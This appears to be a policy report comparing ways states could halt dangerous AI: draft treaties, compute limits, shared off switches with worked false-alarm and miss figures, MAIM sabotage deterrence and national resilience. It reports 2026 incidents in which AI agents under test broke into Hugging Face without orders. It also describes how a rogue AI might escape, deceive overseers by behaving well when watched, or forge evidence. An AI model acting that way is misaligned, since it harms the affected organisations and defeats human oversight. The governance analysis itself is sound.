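Other proposals would intervene earlier, while developers are training or testing a model. The strictest is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would let developers continue as long as auditors found the risk acceptable. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) sets out a plan for emergency preparedness agreements. It came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

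| Design | Trigger | Powers | Who decides | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Treaty Organisation | Offering a high-capability API, or an AI that misbehaves | Sets standards, keeps the registry, can have keys suspended | Governments, with industry and other groups; members enforce | No penalty for states specified |
| Draft treaty | Large training runs, large groups of chips, restricted research | Approves or pauses training, monitors chips, inspects sites | A council of 15 states, mostly by majority | No AI chips; sanctions or attack if they pursue ASI |
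| Conditional treaty | Training above a compute threshold | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | National AI safety institutes; states enforce | Incentives to join, such as trade |
| Preparedness agreements | Tripwires and early-warning thresholds | Registration, incident reports, contingency plans | National safety authorities, which meet in a common body | Possible loss of access to markets |

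### The draft treaty, article by article

Under Article I of the draft treaty, each member promises not to build ASI and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. Article II defines ASI as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft relies on what inspectors can measure.

Article III creates an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), whose council includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Article IV limits training by the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP):

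- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, states must report a training run to ISIA before it starts and supply the training code. ISIA can monitor the run and pause it. If ISIA does not respond within 30 days the run can go ahead, though ISIA can extend the deadline.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³.

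Article V requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that ISIA monitors. This supports the limit on training. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone trying to train a banned model faster would have to hide a larger group of chips.

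Articles VI to IX extend the controls to chip factories and research. ISIA could ban work on more efficient training methods, interview scientists and monitor where former AI researchers go. Article X allows a majority of the council to order an inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours.

Under Article XI, a state accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Under Article XII, these may include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They are meant as a last resort, and the attacking state must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. But it can act without waiting for the council, which reviews the action afterwards.

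The draft is mainly about preventing more powerful systems, so people could keep running existing models, many of which already exceed its training limit. Scher and colleagues, whose fuller version of the agreement keeps the thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. None of the draft's fifteen articles explains how states would find and stop escaped copies of a model, although Article XII might cover attacks on the machines running them. Monitoring would still help, because a rogue AI would have fewer powerful machines on which to run unnoticed.

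### Audits and tripwires

Scholefield and colleagues would use the compute threshold to decide which models need scrutiny. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in countries such as the UK, would set the threshold and examine the models during development. If an institute judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk of misuse or loss of control, member states would have to ensure that its development paused. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. Ideally, the rules would also cover military models and any international laboratory.

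Researchers do not agree on where the threshold should be. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed treaty proposals in which regulation starts anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The UK institute has also said that the tests cannot certify a system as safe, so an institute could approve a model that later escaped. The draft treaty avoids this problem by banning large training runs without judging each model, but the ban would also block harmless models.

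The IDAIS scientists concentrated more on what AI systems do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which they wrote in Beijing, lists five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its own power unduly;
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own;
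- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other four.

Six months later, in Venice, the group proposed ways to enforce these limits. Each state would register its advanced models and set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to a red line. Developers whose models passed a threshold would have to make a detailed case that those models were safe. National authorities would meet in an international body and prepare a global contingency plan for severe incidents. Control would stay with the national authorities at first, but the scientists wanted states to develop a stronger international regime later.

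The contingency plan makes this proposal more relevant to a rogue AI than the draft treaty or the conditional treaty, which focus on prevention. However, the scientists left the plan's contents to governments, and the red lines also need more detail. The Hugging Face break-in came close to crossing the red line on cyberattacks, because the agents attacked another company without orders. But that red line requires "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and the statement does not define how much harm is serious.

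Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War helped prepare the way for nuclear treaties. IDAIS has since turned to more immediate dangers. Its 2026 London meeting focused on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and mentioned loss of control as a challenge still ahead, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

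### States outside the treaty

A limit on training does little good if developers can move to a country that has not accepted it. Replying to this objection, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the Scher et al. agreement, lists several ways in which non-members could undermine it. They could build ASI themselves or host laboratories that moved there to escape the rules. They could also hire some of the few researchers able to advance the field, or find methods that need fewer chips. Companies in non-member states would have lower safety costs, so companies in member states might lobby against the treaty.

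The team's answer depends on AI chips coming from only a few companies. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the processors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the United States, China and their close allies cooperated, they could deny new chips to everyone else, whose existing chips would wear out.

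Members would get access to supervised computing power, with technical help for poorer countries. Non-members could face import bans on their AI services, then sanctions, and eventually the seizure or destruction of their hardware. A state could not escape the treaty's limits by leaving, because Article XV of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must give up its large groups of chips or permanently disable them.

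These measures might work against a small state with few chips, but they would be much weaker against a great power. Other countries could not easily deny the United States chips that American companies design, or safely bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, one of the precedents for the draft, probably limited the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and did the same.

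The US science adviser told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that Washington "totally rejects" a global scheme to control superintelligence, according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. China has sounded more favourable. Xi Jinping called in July for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and emergency response systems, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He did not say that China would accept foreign limits on its own models, and a framework that depends on consensus would let China refuse them.

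Neither country signed a statement that Finland and Norway promoted at the UN in September. It proposed exploring a new international institution and had the support of 20 countries and the European Union, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore were among the supporters. India, France, Italy and Poland were not, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He would consider putting it outside the UN so that nobody rejected it just for being part of the UN.

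A smaller coalition could pressure outsiders through trade. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in November that companies should have to accept agreed AI security principles before they can sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. IDAIS had already proposed making market access depend on compliance with global standards. Such a rule could influence American companies that want European customers even if the US government refused to join, but it would have little effect on a military programme or a laboratory that sells nothing.

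Some countries might willingly join a treaty but still be unable to do much. According to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, a UN official said that high-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to AI incidents and low-income countries have six. A rogue AI on servers in a low-income country could be hard to stop even if the government wanted to help.

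### Whether a treaty could come in time

Nuclear agreements took years to negotiate. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The START treaty, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arms, took nine years of intermittent talks. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues think an AI treaty is unrealistic in the near future and prefer voluntary standards and closer cooperation between existing institutions.

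At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. But the summit was not meant to produce a treaty or binding rules, Mediafax reported.

Most of the proposals allow for a gradual start. Bayer would begin with the narrow goal of avoiding catastrophe and add optional agreements later. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could already require security audits, make cloud companies identify their customers and set up incident reporting. They think people may support stronger rules only after seeing concrete harm, which incident reports could document. But if governments wait for such evidence, the incident that persuades them might be one they can't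 contain.

Scher and colleagues also want to introduce their agreement in stages and have a text ready before governments want one. They warn that delay would make enforcement harder, because chips would spread and better algorithms would let developers build more capable models with less compute. A treaty could therefore come into force with thresholds already too high. Under the draft treaty, ISIA's director-general could lower them immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

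### Concentrated power

Someone could abuse the power to change the rules quickly. ISIA would see training code, receive copies of monitored models on request and decide which research was illegal. The draft includes some protections. The agency must keep information about lawful training confidential, and two-thirds of the council can dismiss the director-general. The five permanent members of the Security Council have guaranteed seats but no veto.

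Scher and colleagues would replace the 15-member council with one that at first contained only the United States and China, because a smaller group of governments can change the rules faster. Other countries could join the council later, but until then the two rivals would set their limits. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, gives up America's lead and could leak sensitive information. They argue that racing towards ASI is more dangerous and carries a greater authoritarian risk. That argument will persuade few people who think ASI is distant or controllable.

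Bayer's organisation and the conditional treaty leave enforcement to member states, which limits the power of any central body. But governments might be reluctant to enforce rules that would weaken their own companies. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, while states remained responsible for ordering a pause.

The draft treaty's Protective Actions would give the most power to the few states able to carry them out. Any member could attack first if it had credible evidence that someone was pursuing ASI. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action, but non-members would have made no such promise. The draft justifies these attacks as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disagreed about how far it allows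 a state to strike first.

A central agency could be attacked, as well as abused by governments. ISIA would hold a register of every large group of AI chips, which members would update at least every 90 days. An intruder or a rogue AI that got into its systems could learn where the chips were and perhaps how inspectors monitored them. If only the agency could order a shutdown, an attacker could prevent one by disabling the agency. This is an argument for giving several states separate power to halt AI systems.

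## Giving several states separate power to halt AI systems

Separate control would divide the power to halt AI systems among several states, so that no one body held a master switch.

A state might want a share of that power so that it can veto a halt and stop rivals from switching off its AI systems on a pretext. It might also want to be able to order a halt alone, in case a rogue AI threatens it and the other states do nothing. No arrangement can give every state both powers, because if each state can veto a halt, none can order one alone.

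### Three structures of control

National switches are the simplest structure. Each state can halt only the compute on its own territory. Governments could set this up without letting foreigners into their data centres, and could promise one another to use the switches in certain emergencies. The arrangement fails if a rogue AI has copies in several countries and one of those countries cannot or will not act.

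With a shared switch, several states hold keys to one mechanism that can halt AI systems in all their territories. An authorisation rule sets how many must agree. Unless the rule requires unanimity, each state has to accept that the others might halt machines on its soil against its wishes.

Without an agreement, states can also keep the ability to disrupt AI projects anywhere, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing. This might work against a government that refuses to cooperate, but that government would probably treat it as an attack.

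Dividing the key to a shared switch is the easy part, and the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do it in 1979. To let any two of three holders recover a secret number, a computer in effect draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at that number, then gives each holder one point on the line. Any two points fix the line and reveal the number. A single point is useless, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. ICANN, which manages internet domain names, has a similar rule for its most important cryptographic key. At least three of seven volunteers from around the world must take part before its staff can use the key.

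The key only determines who can send the command to halt. Stopping the machines against the host government's wishes would also require tamper-resistant devices on the chips or in the data centres.

Designers would also have to decide what the machines do when they hear nothing from the holders. If the machines run until they receive a command to stop, an attacker can prevent a halt by cutting the holders' communications. Requiring a fresh permit every few days avoids this, because the machines stop when their last permit expires. Permits are the better fail-safe against a rogue AI, but an ordinary intruder or a broken cable could then shut down computers that hospitals and banks depend on.

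### The Off Switch scenario

Barnett and Scher (2025) describe the most ambitious use of a shared switch in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Both work at MIRI, which proposed the treaty led by the United States and China. Their "Off Switch" would be the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for halting dangerous AI development and use worldwide, possibly for decades. They want governments to build it before they agree whether to use it, so that a halt is possible if needed.

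The switch could have several levels, since stopping criminals from misusing a model takes different measures from stopping a rogue AI. Barnett and Scher suggest that a first version might operate only inside the United States. They leave open who would control the full version, mentioning the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. Only a coalition whose members held separate keys would give states separate control. If the US government controlled it, the system would be the master switch that other states fear.

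They also ask how to secure the switch against a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve. Such an AI might use the switch to shut off other AI activity, including any counter-AIs sent to block it.

They think the hardest part is persuading governments to build the switch at all. They rate the risks of losing control, misuse and war as low under a successful Off Switch, and the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium. These ratings are their own judgements and assume that the switch works, which it might not if capable models had already spread widely.

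### How many keys?

The effect of an authorisation rule is easiest to see with numbers. The ones below are invented.

Three states each hold a key to a shared switch. In any year, each has a 2% chance of turning its key when there is no rogue AI. When there is one, each has a 10% chance of failing to turn its key. The three make their mistakes independently. A false alarm is a halt when there is no rogue AI, and a miss is a failure to halt a rogue AI.

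| Who can trigger a halt | False alarms per year | Misses per rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 2% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| All three together | 0.0008% | 27.1% |

If any one of the three states can trigger a halt, the switch works unless all three fail, and the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But any of the three might also raise a false alarm. The chance that none does is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 5.9%.

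With a two-of-three rule, a miss requires at least two failures. The probability of exactly two failures is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the probability of three is 0.1%, so the chance of a miss is 2.8%. The same calculation with 2% in place of 10% gives a 0.12% chance of a false alarm. That figure is slightly too high, because it counts two mistaken key turns in the same year as agreement even if they happen months apart.

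Requiring all three states to agree almost eliminates false alarms. But when a halt is needed, all three act only 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so they miss more than a quarter of rogue AIs.

If a rogue AI runs in all three countries, national switches have the same 27.1% chance of a miss as a unanimity rule, because each government has to halt its own machines. The chance that at least one country wrongly shuts down its own systems is 5.9% each year, the same false alarm rate as letting anyone act, although each false alarm affects only one country. If the rogue AI runs in one country, the miss rate is 10%, no worse than with a single body.

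A two-of-three rule does better than a single body in both columns. Whether it is also better than letting any state act alone depends on how much more damage a miss does than a false alarm. Suppose a rogue AI appears once every 20 years on average. Letting any one state act would be better only if a miss did more than about 43 times as much damage as a needless halt. People who think a rogue AI could kill everyone would say a miss is easily that bad, while those who expect something more like the Hugging Face break-in would prefer the two-of-three rule. Requiring all three states to agree would be better than requiring two only if a needless halt did about ten times as much damage as a miss, which is hard to believe unless a halt could start a war.

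### When the holders fail together

The low figures in the table depend on the holders making their mistakes independently. Real states might not, for several reasons.

The states might all use the same software to detect rogue AI, and so miss the same warning signs. They might also rely on the same source of information. If three governments had relied on OpenAI's assessment of its own alarm before the Hugging Face break-in, none of them would have used its power to halt the system.

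A rogue AI could also deceive all the states with the power to halt it at once, by behaving well wherever it expected them to look or by forging the evidence they shared. A human intruder might also forge that evidence to provoke a needless halt.

A large state could also put political pressure on two smaller ones to turn their keys, or not to turn them because a halt would hurt its companies. Three states in the same alliance might each hold a key but in practice decide together whether to use them.

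Suppose half of each state's mistakes come from a cause that affects all three at once. Each state on its own still has a 2% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, but the results for the group are very different.

| Who can trigger a halt | False alarms per year | Misses per rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Two of three | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| All three together | 1.0% | 19.2% |

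When the states often make mistakes on the same occasions rather than on different ones, misses rise from 0.1% to 5% if any one state can act. Under the two-of-three rule, false alarms become nearly nine times as common and misses twice as common. But false alarms become less common when any one state can act, as do misses under unanimity, because the mistakes are spread over fewer occasions.

States could reduce these shared failures by using different detection software, separate communication lines and their own investigators. Giving the power to halt AI systems to states that are not close allies would also help. China and the United States, for example, are less likely than two allies to accept the same mistaken report without question. They are also less likely to agree in time when the report is true, so their distrust could make each state more likely to miss a rogue AI even as it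 makes their mistakes more independent.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a form of deterrence that needs no shared switch. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival use AI to dominate it. If every power expects such sabotage, they argue, none will try to dominate the others. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

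The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. But a state practising MAIM acts before its rival's project succeeds, rather than threatening to retaliate after an attack as a nuclear power does.

The sabotage would escalate in steps, starting with covert operations and moving on to open cyberattacks. In these first two steps, a state might steal a rival's model weights, degrade its training runs or make its chips fail more often. Physical attacks on data centres would come next, followed by wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

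*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes ways to keep sabotage from turning into a war. Each side would state in advance what it would sabotage and how, so that the other does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a larger one. States would develop better cyberweapons so that they have less need to use missiles. They would also keep advanced chips away from extremists, because threats might not deter such groups. The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. In a more cooperative version of MAIM, states could hold joint off switches for destabilising projects.

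MAIM deters states from building dangerous AI, but it does not stop a rogue AI that is already loose. The threat of sabotage can influence a government that has a project to lose, but no such government controls a system running on stolen servers. Sabotage also needs a known target. A large data centre is easy to find, whereas escaped copies might be on ordinary machines in many countries, including the saboteur's own.

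Some forms of sabotage could make a rogue AI more likely. Stealing a rival's model weights reduces its lead, but it also gives a copy of a dangerous model to people who may not know how to control it.

MAIM could still help indirectly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that states should above all deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors. They think this is a likely way for a country to gain an overwhelming lead and for everyone to lose control. If the threat of sabotage prevented a recursion, it could prevent a rogue AI that no switch would stop.

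### The Threat of Sabotage scenario

Barnett and Scher call a similar situation "Threat of Sabotage". They argue that for it to be stable, states must be able to detect and disrupt a dangerous project in less time than a rival needs for a breakout, a secret advance past the permitted level of AI. If a state needed two months to notice a project and another month to disable it, a rival that could break out in ten weeks would succeed before the state could stop it.

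States could make the arrangement more likely to work by becoming easier to monitor. The Treaty on Open Skies made armies easier to monitor by letting its members fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. States could also slow a breakout by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher note that with enough monitoring of this kind, the arrangement would resemble their Off Switch.

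The scenario also requires AI companies' security to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to get through. Those weaknesses would be dangerous, because an AI agent trying to escape a company's systems might find them too.

Barnett and Scher do not endorse the scenario. They rate its risk of war as high and its risk of loss of control as medium. They write that even if the United States and China stopped seeking dominance over each other, both might rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

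### The multi-sovereign variant

Multi-Sovereign MAIM proposes combining deterrence with a shared international organisation. States would place most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few secure facilities run by the organisation. It could cut off a member that broke the rules, first from the best models and eventually from computing power in general. Members would also hold remote off switches, which they could use against the organisation's wishes.

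A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could trigger a halt. This threshold would prevent a single angry government from stopping everything, while keeping a majority from protecting a dangerous project. In extreme cases, states with the means could also bomb the facilities, which would be far from cities for that reason. This would guard against the organisation itself if someone captured it.

A low threshold in a large group can make both false alarms and misses rare, but adding members helps little if they all fail for the same reason. Suppose any three of ten members can order a halt, and each is as reliable as the three states in the worked example above. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.09% a year and the chance of a miss is less than one in two million. If half of their mistakes have a shared cause, false alarms rise to about 1% and misses to 5%,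 hardly better than with three states.

This variant would be more useful than ordinary MAIM against a rogue AI running in the organisation's facilities, because the members could halt it there without attacking anyone. Copies elsewhere would have much less computing power, but the switches might not reach them. Under the plan, the states with the most chips would also have to give up control of them, and only states with suitable weapons would have the final power to bomb a facility.

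### Hidden projects and vague red lines

Much of the criticism of MAIM is about whether states could see what they are supposed to deter. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the strategy assumes. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that developers might spread their computing over many sites or move it underground. Even if a foreign government could see the buildings, it might not be able to tell how dangerous the model inside was.

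Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most companies' security is also weak enough for a capable state to break in. This is a good reply as long as progress depends on enormous training runs. It is weaker for improvements that developers make after training, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says can considerably increase a model's abilities in ways even the developer does not fully foresee.

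*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat but would get them only if the threat had already worked. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

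States would also need to know which projects would provoke sabotage. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI research could be automated gradually, with no single step that seems worth a confrontation. MIRI adds that fully automated research would be a very late red line. If recursive self-improvement took only days or weeks, rivals might have no time to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have recursive AI self-improvement taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. That is consistent with deterrence, but rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. The victim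 would also notice an attack on the grid at once, while a secret AI project does no visible damage until it is too late.

### Whether sabotage would work, and what it might start

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined rival. Developers save copies of a model during training and can restore one from before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. *Refining MAIM* also draws on two tabletop exercises, in which players acting for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, slowing development but never stopping it. Two exercises are a small sample, and their results depend on what the organisers assumed sabotage could do.

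In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the strategy, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state threatened with sabotage has little more to lose by defying the threat than by giving in. It loses its AI programme if it gives in or is sabotaged, and defiance might succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would aim the threat at especially risky methods, above all a recursion, so a government that gave in could continue with safer work. A rival that pressed on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would face harsher measures as the sabotage escalated. This answers much of the objection, but it relies on the more dangerous steps. If cyberattacks only delay a project, deterring a determined state depends on the threat of missiles or a wider war.

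Sabotage might also provoke a disproportionate response. Wildeford and Delaney say the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that sabotaging an American data centre was too dangerous, and the United States, knowing this, might ignore the threat of sabotage.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. A leader who had not accepted its logic could mistake a limited attack on a data centre for the start of a war. The paper also predicts that such a regime would be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms would keep making dangerous AI easier to build. But it acknowledges that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

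Hendrycks and Khoja rely heavily on that last point. They argue that fear of a rival's superintelligence would tempt states to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that agreed steps would at least make the attacks more limited and predictable. They reject the RAND commentary's description of the threats as "unilateral and coercive", and say that the coercion comes from the state that seeks dominance. That may be right, but it does little to reduce the danger, because the state under attack could also claim self-defence. A shared switch avoids part of this problem, because the host government has agreed in advance to let others halt its machines.

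In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates the chance that MAIM will happen, using the case of an American lead and Chinese sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect US-controlled superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. These are one researcher's estimates, and the result is sensitive to them. Adding ten percentage points to each would give 39%, and subtracting ten would give 15%.

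Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, does not think the threat of sabotage is credible enough to rely on. He proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the United States and China restrain their own programmes, reassure each other about their intentions and make their societies more resilient. Either state can start building resilience by itself, but restraint and reassurance depend on what the other side does.

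## Relying on national defences instead of shared ones

A government that does not trust its rivals can still prepare for a rogue AI on its own. It can protect its power grid and hospitals, decide in advance who may disconnect a network, and train the people who would do it. This needs no treaty or foreign inspectors and can start at once. After the Medicare breach, for example, Australia could assign staff to watch its security mailbox around the clock without asking any other country.

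A state that relies on its own defences also keeps its freedom of action. No rival can veto its response or halt its computers on a pretext, and it does not have to show foreigners how its monitoring works.

Much national preparation for a rogue AI is useful even if one never appears. A hospital that can run for a week on paper records is better off whether the attacker is an escaped agent, a criminal gang or a foreign army. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their form or timing. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, which simulated an AI crisis, similarly wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan made before the crisis, according to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025).

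Resilience may even help a country compete, since it gains little from AI systems that it has to keep switching off. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of a competitive national AI strategy.

But the approach suits rich countries best. Low-income countries, with hardly any AI incident teams, would have few defences to rely on.

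### The AGI Rideout strategy

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers David Frelinger and Karl Mueller (2026) develop a national strategy of this kind for the United States. They start from the danger of an all-out race to AGI, in which each state believes that the winner will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They would have the United States give priority to avoiding disaster, whatever course AI takes, and to keeping its long-term options open, rather than concentrate on winning the race or try to slow it down.

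They recommend making the "AI ecosystem" more resilient, which would include the companies and machines that AI depends on. They also want the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's military AI as it evolves. Together, these measures are supposed to deter war without disrupting American technological progress.

Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Strategists then asked whether a country's forces could "ride out" a nuclear attack and still strike back. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who discussed AI and deterrence with 80,000 Hours, treated this second-strike capability as central to nuclear deterrence. A country with missiles in submarines did not have to launch at the first alarm, and its enemy had less to gain from striking first. Similarly, a country that could survive a rival's sudden advance in AI would have less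 reason to attack out of fear.

Only half of this reasoning applies to a rogue AI. Threats of retaliation would not deter it, but the ability to absorb an attack would still be useful.

However, the strategy mainly targets rival states, and weapons against an adversary's military AI might be little use against agents on rented servers in a friendly country. Resilience measures such as spare power and backup copies make a data centre harder for an enemy to disable, but they may also make it harder to shut down when the AI inside is the danger. Hardened data centres would also undermine MAIM, which depends on states being able to sabotage each other's projects.

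### Detection, escalation and containment

Somani and colleagues' RAND study of preparedness for a loss of control divides the response into detection, escalation and containment. Escalation means passing an alarm to people who can treat it as an emergency. The study found that there is no threshold for declaring an emergency and that companies' escalation policies differ. It recommended measures for each stage.

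| Stage | What developers should do | What governments should do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Develop standard tests and make them more reliable | Track compute and share information |
| Escalation | Write escalation protocols and hold regular drills | Consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers |
| Containment | Prepare containment measures that are rapid and flexible | Strengthen the security of model weights |

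Some of these remedies might have helped in 2026. With a strict escalation protocol, OpenAI might have stopped its test after the alarm of 27 June, before the agents reached Hugging Face. A duty to report might have led it to tell Australia about the Medicare breach sooner.

However, an American law might have required a company to report only to the US government. Australia could pass its own law, but would struggle to enforce it against a company that did no business there. Somani and colleagues also recommend closer international coordination, so their study supports national preparation but does not suggest that it is enough.

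Other researchers have proposed scales that could supply the missing thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a five-level scale. Level 2 includes isolated incidents with AI systems in ordinary use, and level 3 means a consistent pattern across several uses. Signs of level 4 include measurable harm and evidence that an AI is concealing its behaviour. At level 5, attempts to correct the system no longer work. The Hugging Face break-in is hard to place on this scale because it did measurable harm but came from a test rather than a product in ordinary use.

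*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses three classes of severity to keep the response in proportion to the incident. A scale like this could work inside one country. But if two governments used different scales, an incident that was an emergency in one country might look routine in the other.

Lawmakers have also begun to address the danger. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites California's Senate Bill 53 and a bill in the US Senate. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, found that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan was an ambitious start but left open how officials would carry it out and what authority they would have.

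### The American position

The US government prefers national control for a different reason. It fears that shared rules would slow it down. Speaking to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" to manage carefully. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports the phrase as "robust regulation", which could include American laws, but several other reports also give the word as "globalist".

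Trump has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In an interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November, he had said, "I don't mind guardrails," but he did not want rules that would leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, as *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes him as adding, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it."

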